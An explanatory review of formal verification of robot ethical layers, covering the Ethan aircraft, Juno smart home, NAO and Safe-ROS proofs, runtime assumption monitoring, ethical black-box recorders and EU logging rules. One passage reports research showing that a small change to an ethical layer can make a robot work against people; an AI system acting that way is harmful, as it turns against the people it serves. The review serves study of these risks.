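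In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes two more searches beyond the intruder scenario. One used unnamed plans and tried every combination of concerns they might violate. The other kept the plans and their consequences fixed but varied which plans were available, and confirmed that the aircraft lands on a road only if it has no field to land in.

The 2016 result is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". It never knowingly picks an unethical plan unless every available plan is unethical, and then it picks the least unethical. It accepts the planner's labels without checking them, so it can unknowingly pick an unethical plan if those labels are wrong. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), a survey, contrasts this ranking of plans with the more common approach of classing each choice as ethical or unethical.

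The first version used hard-coded plans for each scenario instead of a working route planner. Like the consequence engine, the agent needed extra beliefs for verification with AJPF. The paper describes this as undesirable because such beliefs can affect how the program runs.

The theorem does not cover choices the agent makes before its ordinary plans run out. Dennis and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a human pilot who disregards the Rules of the Air to save lives. Ethan disregards them only when no lawful plan is available or the lawful plans have failed, so it would try a lawful plan first even if that plan would kill someone.

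Ethan's design is also only partly separate. The route planner is outside the agent, but the ethical rules are built into how the agent selects plans. Its designers considered sending the ethical policy to the planner and having the planner return the most ethical plan, but decided against this because it would reveal the policy to the planner.

### A smart home with changing values

Ethan's programmers must know every context in advance, and only one can apply at a time. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents Juno, a smart-home agent that relaxes the second restriction, so more than one context can apply at once. In Juno, a context is a condition, such as "it is night", together with the changes it makes to the agent's values. By default, being safe is worth 50, being able to see is worth 10 and using electricity is worth −1. At night,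 being able to see is worth 0 and being awake is worth −1.

In each cycle, Juno restores the default values and applies the changes for every context that currently holds. It then passes the result to HERA, an existing ethical reasoner, which decides which actions are permissible. Two contexts that can hold at the same time must not give different values to the same thing, so the order in which Juno applies their changes does not matter.

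HERA can apply different ethical theories. Its utilitarian version permits only the actions with the highest total value. Its Kantian version forbids using a person merely as a means, which it expresses as

∀p: means(p) → end(p)

In the Kantian version, anyone an action affects on the way to its goal must also benefit from that goal. The utilitarian home will switch on a games console to quiet noisy children so that a parent can watch television. The Kantian home will not, because the children gain nothing from the parent's viewing, but it will switch on the console if the parent wants to wrap the children's Christmas presents.

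Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove one property for both versions:

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

Here D means that the agent has attempted the action. The checker tried every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them. Juno exists only as software, and the paper gives no running time for the proof. The Kantian result also depends on utilitarian reasoning, because the Kantian rule can only veto actions and the home uses the utilitarian reasoner to choose among those that remain. The property shows only that the home eventually attempts an evacuation, which doesn't guarantee that anyone gets out.

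The home that would not evacuate used a third theory, the principle of double effect. This principle can permit a bad side effect, but it forbids using a bad result as a means to a good one. In Dennis and Fisher's simplified model, having the lights on has a value of -1 and people being safe has a value of 10, so switching on the lights and evacuating at night has a net value of 9. But people need the lights to see their way out, so the reasoner forbade switching them on as a bad means to a good end.

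The designers had not noticed what the principle implied for their model, and at first they could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the cost to electricity consumption, which is a by-product of the lights and does not help people get out.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reports that model checkers could not handle changing ethical requirements in real time. Juno avoids the problem because its developers check all the contexts beforehand. If a resident later changes the home's values, someone must run the check again. A failed check would at least produce a counterexample, a situation where the new values lead to the wrong action.

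### Safe-ROS and the line between safety and ethics

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) verified a safety system for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that passes messages between a robot's programs. The robot's ordinary navigation software plans the route and issues speed commands, while a small BDI agent monitors data from a laser scanner. The agent enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

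The agent has a single plan. When it believes the robot is too close to something, it sends a stop signal and adds the belief that the robot has stopped. A separate Python program, the orchestrator, normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero.

Benjumea and colleagues wrote the requirement in FRET, a tool that translates structured English into temporal logic, and used AJPF to prove

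□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

AJPF cannot express deadlines, so the formula uses "eventually" in place of "immediately". The formula also refers to a belief that the agent's own plan adds, so it could be true even if a motor fault kept the robot moving.

Benjumea and colleagues verified the orchestrator's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover. Dafny proved three obligations, which together show that the orchestrator outputs zero speed while a stop is in force and otherwise leaves commands unchanged. The proof applies to a Dafny model, not to the Python code. It does not cover how the real robot restarts, because in the model only a "false" message lifts the stop, whereas they describe the Python program as resuming once stop signals cease.

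The team tested the system on a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot made by AgileX, in a simulated nuclear waste store and a physical laboratory. The robot had to visit three inspection points and return. In the simulation, the agent stopped the robot so often that the team adjusted the navigation software, and the agent still had to intervene several times. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped each time. The team does not report the number of trials.

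The prototype's safety agent is less independent than the design requires, because it shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software. A faulty scanner could give both wrong data. Benjumea and colleagues also warn that stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot stops beside a hazard.

Safe-ROS makes a morally important decision without moral reasoning. Dennis and Fisher, following the philosopher James Moor, call a system explicitly ethical if it reasons about right and wrong when it decides, and implicitly ethical if its designers built it to behave well without such reasoning. Safe-ROS is implicitly ethical by this definition because it does not compare options or weigh values, and its rule protects a waste container as much as a person.

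Safe-ROS is better evidence for separation than for verified ethics, because its agent's response is written in advance, whereas Juno has to arrive at evacuation by applying an ethical theory. The property alone does not settle this, since Juno's evacuation property is also described as a "simple safety property" in the paper on Juno. The Safe-ROS proof covers part of the connection between the separate module and the wheels, which the proofs about Ethan, Juno and the NAO do not.

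### Rules for care robots and other systems

Several other recent projects start from SLEEC rules, which state social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements in a structured form. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes checking a design for ALMI, a care robot. Engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning, and a tool tests whether it conforms to the rules.

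In the example, the designers mistakenly make the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The tool detects the violation and produces the sequence of events that leads to it. Once a design passes, other tools can translate it into code for a simulator or robot. If the translation is correct, this reduces the gap between model and program that limited the NAO proof.

In *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) use abstract state machines, a mathematical notation for how a system changes, to analyse whether SLEEC rules themselves are correct and well formed. This analysis could find a faulty rule before anyone builds a robot to follow it.

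Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, classify an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then use model checking to answer questions about its behaviour over time. They tested the method's computing demands on a prototype. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, in *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, use formal properties to check whether an agent in a multi-agent system follows the ethical rule that is supposed to resolve conflicts between moral rules.

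### Explained but not proved

Some of the best-known work on ethical machines offers explanations instead of formal proofs. GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, derives an ethical principle from cases on which people generally agree. According to their project website, Machine Ethics, they identify the duties at stake in the cases, then find a principle that balances those duties when they conflict. A machine can use the principle to choose an action and to justify its choice.

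According to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, the Andersons evaluate such machines with an "ethical Turing test". The test compares a machine's answers to dilemmas with an ethicist's, and the machine passes if enough of them match. Unlike the proofs about Ethan, this tests whether the principle is a good one, but only for the dilemmas in the test.

Cardoso and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, used several BDI agents to build an ethical governor, a name for an ethical layer that checks a robot's proposed actions, but evaluated it only in simulation. Their program follows Dennis and Fisher's proposal for separate evidential reasoners and an arbiter. In one case study, set on a grid, a robot protects a person from radiation. A safety reasoner tends to send the robot towards the person, and an autonomy reasoner tends to keep it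 away. The program counts the person as annoyed once the robot has stayed close for more than three steps in a row.

Suppose an annoyed person is near a highly radioactive square and the robot is some distance away. The safety reasoner suggests approaching and the autonomy reasoner suggests staying put, each with a value of 3. Cardoso and colleagues gave safety a weight of 1.2, so approaching scores 3.6 against 3 and is chosen. With equal weights, the arbiter would keep whichever suggestion it examined first. A model checker could check whether the order of two messages can determine whether the robot helps.

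The simulation ran for 200 steps with each of several weightings. Giving autonomy more weight increased the person's exposure to radiation. Giving safety more weight annoyed the person more often without reducing exposure, because warnings already had high values. In a second case study, a smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Four reasoners, for safety, law, privacy and reliability, each recommend an action with "yes", "no" or "maybe". In the sample run, only the privacy reasoner answered "yes", so the home warned the teenager instead of the parents.

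Separate ethical layers have also run on robots without a formal proof. Bremner and colleagues described theirs as the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning, which implies that the earlier layer by Vanderelst and Winfield was not formally verified. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a demonstration in which a separate subsystem applied a SLEEC rule while ARI, a humanoid robot, guided a user through exercises. The robot carried out the correct obligation for the situation.

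The table compares the main formally checked agents, including the consequence engine and the NAO. The first five share an author, Dennis, and all rely on AJPF, so an undetected fault in that tool could undermine most of the evidence.

| Agent | Result | Tool | Cost of checking | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine (2015) | Lets the human fall only if every alternative does too | AJPF | Almost 2 hours for one property | Simulated grid |
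| Ethan aircraft (2016) | Picks the least unethical plan, given its beliefs | AJPF | 21–25 seconds per property in the first version | Software with hard-coded plans |
| NAO (2019) | Follows the order of Asimov's laws | AJPF | 43–52 seconds per property for two tasks; 64–76 hours for three | Physical robot |
| Juno smart home (2021) | Eventually attempts to evacuate in a fire | AJPF | No figure | Software |
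| Safe-ROS (2025) | Agent responds to obstacles; stop signal overrides navigation | AJPF and Dafny | No figure | Simulation and physical robot |
| Ghosh and Smith's system (2025) | Answers questions about obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions | Model checking | No figure | Software prototype |
| ALMI care robot (2026) | Faulty design fails an emergency rule | RoboChart and a conformance checker | No figure | Design model |

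## What does a proof about the ethical layer leave unproved?

The proof about the NAO covers only the step in which the ethical decision module receives its inputs and selects a task. That is one of six steps in the decision the robot made in the "save human" run, when it walked into the path of a second NAO that was heading for a dangerous object.

| Step | What happened in the run | Within the proof? |
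|---|---|---|
| Perception | Four cameras tracked markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second | No |
| Prediction | The simulation module guessed the stand-in's goal and simulated both robots' paths | No |
| Thresholds | The researchers set 1.5 metres as a good enough distance from danger | No |
| Translation | Python functions turned predicted distances into answers such as "task 1 is better for the human than task 2" | No |
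| Choice | The module compared five tasks and selected an interception point | Yes, for two or three tasks |
| Execution | The robot's controller turned the task into movements | No |

### From sensor to motor

In Bremner and colleagues' experiments, the tracking system supplied every position, so the robot did not have to find the stand-in with its own cameras. The researchers had also told it in advance which object was dangerous. A robot in a kitchen would have to work out the positions and the dangers for itself.

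Bremner and colleagues also programmed the stand-in for a person to follow the rules that the robot's simulation assumed, but real people change their minds, pause halfway and walk around robots. The researchers call these assumptions a crude theory of mind (an ability to predict what others will do) and suggest developing better models of human decisions in future work.

The module's rules use yes-or-no facts such as "the human is close to danger", which another program has to derive from measurements. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that there are many ways to do this. For example, "close" could mean distance or the time before the person reaches the hazard. A child running towards a hot stove from three metres away is farther from it than an adult standing one metre away, but is closer in time.

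The thresholds matter just as much, and the proof doesn't check them. Bremner and colleagues counted a robot as in danger within 1 metre of the dangerous object, and set the threshold at 1.5 metres to allow for errors in the simulation. The model checker tried every possible result of each comparison without using either number, so the same proof would hold with a threshold of 1.5 centimetres. The module would then accept a task that left a person 2 centimetres from the dangerous object, and the robot would hardly ever intervene.

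After choosing a task, the module stores a belief that names it. The controller reads the belief and tries to carry out the task, but the proof does not cover whether the robot stays upright or arrives in time. The layer updated about once a second, which was often enough for a stand-in that walked at 2 centimetres a second. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover almost all of the 1.5-metre threshold distance between updates.

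### A correct choice and a burned hand

Suppose a home robot uses the same decision module and threshold. The room contains a table, a hob and an open stairwell. The hob is on, but a faulty heat sensor reports that it is cold, so the robot labels it safe. The robot labels only the stairwell, 3 metres beyond the hob, as dangerous. A person tells the robot to go to the table and then walks towards the hob.

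The robot's controller proposes two tasks:

| Task | Person's predicted distance from danger | Person's real distance from danger | Obeys the command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the table | 3 m | 0 m | Yes |
| Walk to the hob, which blocks the person's way | 4 m | 1 m | No |

Both predictions are above 1.5 metres, so the tasks tie on human safety and the module does not request interception points. It then chooses between the tasks on obedience, so the robot goes to the table and the person burns a hand.

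The module satisfied all three of its verified properties. According to its inputs, the other task was no better for the person and was worse for obedience, which outranks the robot's own safety. With the correct label, both tasks would have left the person within 1.5 metres of danger. The module would have requested interception points and, if the robot could reach one in time, sent it to block the way. Repeating the decision every second does not help while the hob still has the wrong label.

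*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) draws conclusions about what a robot does only after assuming that its sensors and motors work correctly. In the kitchen, the module followed its order of priorities but the label was wrong, so the proof gave no assurance that the robot would protect the person.

Engineers can prove properties of some other components separately. Dennis gives an example in a keynote paper, also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, about a rescue rover that must recharge when it needs to. The argument combines four properties of the rover's parts:

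1. If the plan execution agent believes that the battery is low, it asks for a recharge.
2. If the goal agent believes that a recharge is needed, it makes the charger the target.
3. Every route from the route planner includes the target.
4. If the plan execution agent has a route to the charger, it tells the control system to follow it.

The third property concerns an ordinary algorithm rather than a BDI agent, so the researchers proved it with a different method, Event-B. The whole argument still starts from a belief about the battery. If the battery monitor wrongly reports a full charge, all four properties can hold while the rover runs out of power.

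Charisi and colleagues think fully formal verification of a complete, complex system is probably unrealistic. They suggest that developers state clearly how much they have verified, so that a regulator, manufacturer or user can decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### The program and the model

The proof about the NAO also depends on the robot's program matching the model that AJPF checked. The robot ran Python, and a translator turned the module's rules into a Java model. Most BDI languages have a formal definition of how programs run, but Python does not, so Bremner and colleagues had to supply one for their rules. If that definition differs from what Python does, the proof applies to a different program from the one the robot runs.

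Programmers can reduce this gap by writing the agent in a language that AJPF checks directly. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of Gwendolen, a BDI language for which AJPF checks the same code that the agent runs in operation. Bremner and colleagues chose Python because few roboticists know BDI languages and connecting programs in two languages creates more opportunities for error. Using Gwendolen therefore brings the proof closer to the agent's code but may make the connection to the rest of the robot less reliable.

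Some properties need a simplified model whatever the language. AJPF cannot express time limits, so it could not check how long a car takes to join a convoy. To check this, Dennis and colleagues built a simpler version of the agent for another model checker, UPPAAL. This version left out many details, including how the agent handles unexpected messages. They used AJPF to check the full agent's other properties.

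A proof also applies only to the version of the layer that engineers checked. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) found that a small change to an ethical layer could make a robot work against people. They concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse, and that preventing it requires governance backed by law.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Researchers often keep the model checker's search manageable by assuming that some combinations of inputs never occur, as Bremner and colleagues did with cyclic comparisons. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) proposes monitoring those assumptions while the system runs.

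Their example is a cruise control agent that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. These can combine in 16 ways each time the agent checks its inputs. The researchers reduced this number by assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once.

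They then showed how an assumption can hide a fault. The original agent overrode a driver who tried to accelerate in unsafe conditions. The researchers removed the override because many people think a car should not overrule its driver. They wanted to prove that, once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually either believes so again or brakes. The modified agent does not have this property, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions can prevent it from braking. The model checker still passed the agent when the researchers assumed that drivers never do this.

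In a motorway simulation, the researchers could crash the car by accelerating it in unsafe conditions. The monitor reported a broken assumption at the moment the car accelerated.

The method uses one description of the assumptions for both model checking and runtime monitoring, so engineers don't risk a mismatch between two versions. They write a trace expression, a formal description of which events may happen and in what order. Software turns it into a model of the surroundings that gives the model checker only the permitted inputs. While the system runs, a monitor reports any event that the same expression does not allow.

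Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, added a language close to English for writing the assumptions. They also tested the method on a simulation of Curiosity, NASA's Mars rover. The results show how much a proof can depend on its assumptions:

| Agent | Any combination of inputs | With assumptions | Average time for the monitor to check an event |
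|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 states, about 12 minutes | 2,947 states, about 4.5 minutes | 0.5 milliseconds |
| Mars rover | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 seconds | 0.68 milliseconds |

One assumption about the rover was that its camera mast opens whenever the agent commands it to. The researchers made the mast fail in the simulation. When the agent then ordered the rover to turn, the monitor reported a violation because confirmation that the mast was open should have come first. It could not detect the failure before that order because the confirmation might only have been late.

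Ferrando and colleagues suggest that when an assumption is broken, the robot can hand control to a person, switch to a failsafe system, or reason about whether its current situation is safe. Dennis adds the option of recording the violation for later analysis, which helps developers but does not protect anyone at the time.

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe more specific responses. Their robot would carry a description of its parts and of the limits within which a regulator has certified it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the robot can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned. It can then notify its operator, change its mission, ignore the sensor or rely on other sensors.

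When one of the proof's assumptions fails, a robot that protects people may have no harmless response. If it stops, it may fail to intercept someone in danger. Handing control to a person works only if someone is available and has time to act. Engineers would need to verify the robot's response separately, because the original proof covers only situations in which its assumptions hold.

Monitoring might not have prevented the burned hand. The monitor compares the robot's beliefs and actions with a list of permitted events, and "the hob is safe" may be a permitted belief. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a sensor that sends wrong data on time is often harder to detect than one that reports too slowly. Engineers could add the assumption that the robot never believes the hob is safe while it believes the hob's switch is on. The monitor would then detect the conflict if the robot read the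 switch correctly.

The method can also raise alarms when nobody is in danger. A driver who presses both pedals breaks an assumption but may not cause a crash. Ferrando and colleagues leave open how to separate dangerous violations from acceptable ones and how to represent noise and uncertainty in beliefs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar idea to learned perception, by working out what the rest of the system needs from a neural network and monitoring whether the network's outputs meet those needs.

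Runtime monitoring is not yet a routine part of the case for a robot's safety. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) report that traditional methods often separate assurance during development from assurance during operation, and that the resulting arguments cannot adapt when the system or its surroundings change.

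### What should engineers prove?

Even with perfect sensors and motors, engineers need a specification to check the layer against. Ideally they would prove that the robot always does the right thing, but Dennis and Fisher observe that many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer. In the best-known version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about such cases, and small changes in presentation can change their answers.

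Dennis and Fisher propose proving two kinds of property instead. The first is that the program correctly applies its ethical theory, which often means that it always chooses the least unethical option according to that theory. The proof that the NAO follows the order of Asimov's laws is an example. Such a proof does not require agreement on the theory.

The second kind uses specific scenarios to test whether the developers chose the right rules. For the unmanned aircraft, they checked that it lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. For the smart home, they tried to prove that it always evacuates people in a fire, whatever the time of day.

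These scenarios work because almost everyone agrees on the answers. The aircraft example also includes a less obvious choice, between a road and a field with power lines. In Dennis and Fisher's list, both options violate only the principle against damaging property, so the code of ethics does not rank them. Someone has to decide which is better before there is anything to check. The method is good at finding rules with clearly unacceptable results, but it does not settle dilemmas.

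Another approach is to ask stakeholders, the people the system will affect, which values matter and in what order. Developers write the answers as explicit rules, and the stakeholders confirm that the rules match their values. One could argue that the system is then correct by construction and needs no further verification.

Dennis and Fisher reject this argument because of the smart home that would not evacuate people at night. Each statement in its short model looked reasonable, and the failure appeared only when the reasoner combined them. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have missed the failure, as the designers did. Stakeholders could approve every rule without realising what the rules imply together.

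Asking stakeholders in advance is also not enough if the system learns its users' values during use. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could store what it learns as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios, and report any preferences that appear to conflict with ordinary ethics.

### One reading of "harm"

Even rules that pass all these checks face a philosophical objection. Charisi and colleagues, citing the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011), argue that programmers can implement a general ethical term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. The meaning of a term such as "harm" or "dignity" depends on context, and programmers cannot build in every possible interpretation.

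For the NAO, harm means coming too close to an object that someone has labelled dangerous. Humiliation, loneliness and the loss of freedom when a robot blocks someone's way do not count. Bremner and colleagues also require every measure of a task to be a number, so a rule about dignity would need a dignity score. Someone must decide what counts as harm and how to measure it before the module runs, and the module only compares the results. On this view, people make most of the moral judgements outside the verified part of the system, and the proof cannot show that they made them well.

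The problem remains if the robot learns its ethics from examples. Charisi and colleagues point out that designers must still choose which features of a situation the robot considers. If they include the consequences of an action but not the motives behind it, they have partly chosen a moral theory.

Engineers can reply that people can at least inspect and dispute an explicit reading. Bremner and colleagues argue that labelling the thresholds lets people who examine the system see their effect. A care worker could read that the robot treats 1.5 metres from a hazard as safe and object that this is too close for someone who falls easily. Charisi and colleagues add that society needs to understand the ethics of such machines so that citizens can lobby their representatives and decide which machines to accept.

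This reply is a good reason to prefer a visible definition of harm to one hidden in a large program, but it does not show that the definition is adequate. Inspection can also miss problems. The smart home's designers could see its whole model and still overlooked what it would do in a fire. People who want to dispute a code of ethics therefore need to read its rules and see how a system following them behaves in realistic scenarios.

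## How does a separate layer help an auditor or accident investigator?

After a robot is involved in an accident, an investigator has to establish what information it had, which options it considered, which rule determined its choice, who set that rule and which version of the software was running. A proof completed before the robot entered service cannot explain the accident. A separate ethical layer makes the investigation easier because the information, the options and the deciding rule all pass through one small program, which can record them as it runs. Someone still has to add the software version and the name of the person who set the rule.

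*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing "audit completeness" separately from task success, because a robot can do its job well and still leave poor records. By this standard, a complete record shows who requested an action, who carried it out, which policy check applied and whether a person reviewed or overrode it.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry an ethical black box, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the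 robot does.

By default, the recorder logs movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds. It can store camera images less often, perhaps every ten seconds, and it logs a user's commands as they arrive. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The 400 records in one of the draft's examples would cover about 13 minutes of continuous operation at one record every two seconds, so someone would have to save the data soon after an accident.

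Each record ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents that helps reveal damaged data. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which gives little protection against tampering because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new one.

Bremner and colleagues kept a fuller log of ethical reasoning for the NAO robot that walked into another robot's path. They recorded each update of the ethical layer and time-stamped every item. The table compares their log with the draft standard.

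| What an investigator needs | NAO log (2019) | Draft standard (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Information the robot had | Positions from the tracking system; all beliefs at each update | Sensor readings, all optional |
| Options considered | Every candidate task, with its scores | No specific field |
| Deciding rule | The rule that fired and the results of the comparisons | Optional decision code, with an optional reason |
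| Who set the rule | Not listed | Required contact details for the person responsible for the robot, but no field for the author of its rules |
| Software version | Not listed | Optional version number for the robot |

Manufacturers could put the missing items in a field that the draft leaves for their use. They would also need to record when each version was installed, because the draft allows only one record about the robot itself, so older entries could appear under the new version number after an update.

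Bremner and colleagues took their account of each decision in the five NAO runs directly from the log. They argue that a person must be able to follow how the robot got from the data to its choice, so sensor data and control records are not enough. Charisi and colleagues similarly recommend recording the internal states of an ethical governor, so that an investigator can find out why it made a wrong decision.

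### Tracing an invented accident

Suppose a care-home robot carrying a tray crosses a corridor and knocks over a resident. Its ethical layer compares tasks first on human safety and then on obedience, as the NAO's did. The following log is invented.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00.0 | Set-up | Layer version 2.4. Minimum safe gap: 0.5 m, reduced from 0.8 m by the site manager on 3 May |
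| 10:15:20.0 | Perception | Resident 2.0 m from the robot's crossing point, approaching at 0.5 m/s |
| 10:15:20.1 | Options | A: cross now. B: wait for the resident to pass |
| 10:15:20.3 | Prediction | A: robot clears the crossing point at 10:15:22.8, smallest gap 0.6 m. B: smallest gap 1.5 m |
| 10:15:20.4 | Decision | Human safety: tie, both gaps above 0.5 m. Obedience: A delivers the tray sooner. A selected |
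| 10:15:20.5 | Output | Task A sent to the controller |
| 10:15:22.4 | Execution | Wheel positions match the planned path and speed |
| 10:15:22.5 | Touch sensor | Collision |

The investigator can check the choice by feeding the logged predictions into version 2.4 of the ethical decision module. If the module selects A again, it applied its rules as designed. If it selects B, either the log is wrong or the robot was running different software. The wheel positions match the plan, so the controller carried out the task correctly. If the robot had stalled halfway across, that would suggest a fault in execution.

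To tell a perception error from a prediction error, the investigator needs evidence from outside the robot, such as footage from a corridor camera. If the footage shows the resident walking at 0.8 metres a second from the start, the robot measured the speed wrongly. At that speed, the resident covers the 2 metres in 2.5 seconds and arrives just before the robot is out of the way. If the resident started at 0.5 metres a second and then sped up, the measurement was right, but the simulator's prediction was wrong because it was based on a constant speed.

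The rules contributed in either case, because under the old limit of 0.8 metres the robot would have waited rather than accept the predicted gap of 0.6 metres. The log records who changed the limit and when, so the investigator can ask the site manager for the reason.

The whole accident took 2.5 seconds. A recorder that followed the draft standard's default interval would have captured the robot's movements only once or twice in that time.

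### When the log is better than an explanation

An explanation written after an accident can be plausible but wrong. Someone who saw only the collision might say that the robot didn't notice the resident, and a program that generates explanations could produce the same account. The log rules this out because it contains the resident's position 2.5 seconds before the impact. The log also comes from the process that made the choice. In the NAO's log, for example, the recorded rule is the one that selected the task.

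Not every controller can produce such a record. Bremner and colleagues say that it is often hard to extract explanations from a program that reduces each option to a single score, and virtually impossible with a neural network. A robot with a suitable log could use it to explain its actions to a user who asks. But the draft standard's designers point out that the robot's controller would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the rule that data flows only one way.

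The layer's log can mislead if an action bypassed the layer. Suppose the care-home robot had chosen to wait, but its collision-avoidance reflex then made it swerve into the resident. The log would show the safe choice but not the swerve. An investigator could find the mismatch by comparing the chosen task with the motor commands, if the recorder stores both.

The log is also incomplete if the decisive judgement came before the layer received its options. The care-home robot compared only crossing now and waiting. If its task planner had already discarded a route that avoided the corridor, the layer's log would not include that route, and a choice between two poor options could look reasonable. The investigator therefore also needs to know which options the planner rejected and why, but a planner that mixes many considerations may have no clear record of this.

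### A staged accident

Researchers have tested recorders by staging accidents and asking people to investigate them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposed three of these staged accidents. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe one they staged in February 2024 with a powered suit that helps its wearer lift things.

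Volunteers acted out the story in a mock warehouse. Paul, who is wearing the suit, scuffles with his co-worker Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores his manager's advice to take a break and starts lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box falls on his face and he is found unconscious. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story in advance. Two volunteer investigators arrived afterwards, inspected the scene and the suit, interviewed six people and then examined the log.

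The recorder was designed to store 12 values every second. Six covered the wearer's muscle signals and the suit's responses to them, and six covered the position, torque and temperature of the suit's elbows. Because of a minor fault that day, the recorder did not capture the muscle signals.

The log was most useful for explaining the falling box. The manager thought Paul had been too upset to control the suit properly, while Paul said the suit had stopped responding. All the values in the log dropped to zero at the time of the accident, which supported Paul's account. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power, and the project team had in fact disconnected it as part of the plan.

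They were much less certain about the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but they could not be confident without the muscle signals.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but they later acknowledge that a faulty recorder could also produce them. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. In this case the investigators had supporting evidence from Paul and the paramedic, who could not move Paul's arm because the suit had stiffened.

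The investigators also found the data hard to understand. They had no exoskeleton expert on the team, and they asked for software that could plot trends or replay events. They thought reading the log before the interviews would have helped them ask better questions. But they saw a risk in starting with the log, because it can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The study had one staged accident, one pair of investigators, and no comparison team working without the log. The suit also had no ethical layer, so the study shows how a record of movements and power can help, but it doesn't show whether people can make good use of a record of ethical reasoning.

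### What the rules require in December 2026

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, published by the engineering association IEEE. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, accident investigators and expert witnesses. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) places the ethical black box draft, which is also voluntary, in the tradition of open standards, which anyone may read and use.

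Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

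The omnibus also changed the rules for machinery, which includes many robots. The AI Act's logging duties will no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 (Machinery Regulation)* (2023) imposes its own logging duties, which begin sooner. Manufacturers must make it possible to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after a machine goes on sale, and this log must be available for five years after each upload. For autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, they must also make it possible to log data about the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and this data must be kept for a year.

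CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone several cybersecurity provisions, including the duty to log software versions, until December 2027. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation had opposed an earlier request for a delay. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists changes up to July 2026, includes no postponement.

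| Rule | Records required | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Depends on the level of transparency chosen | Available, voluntary |
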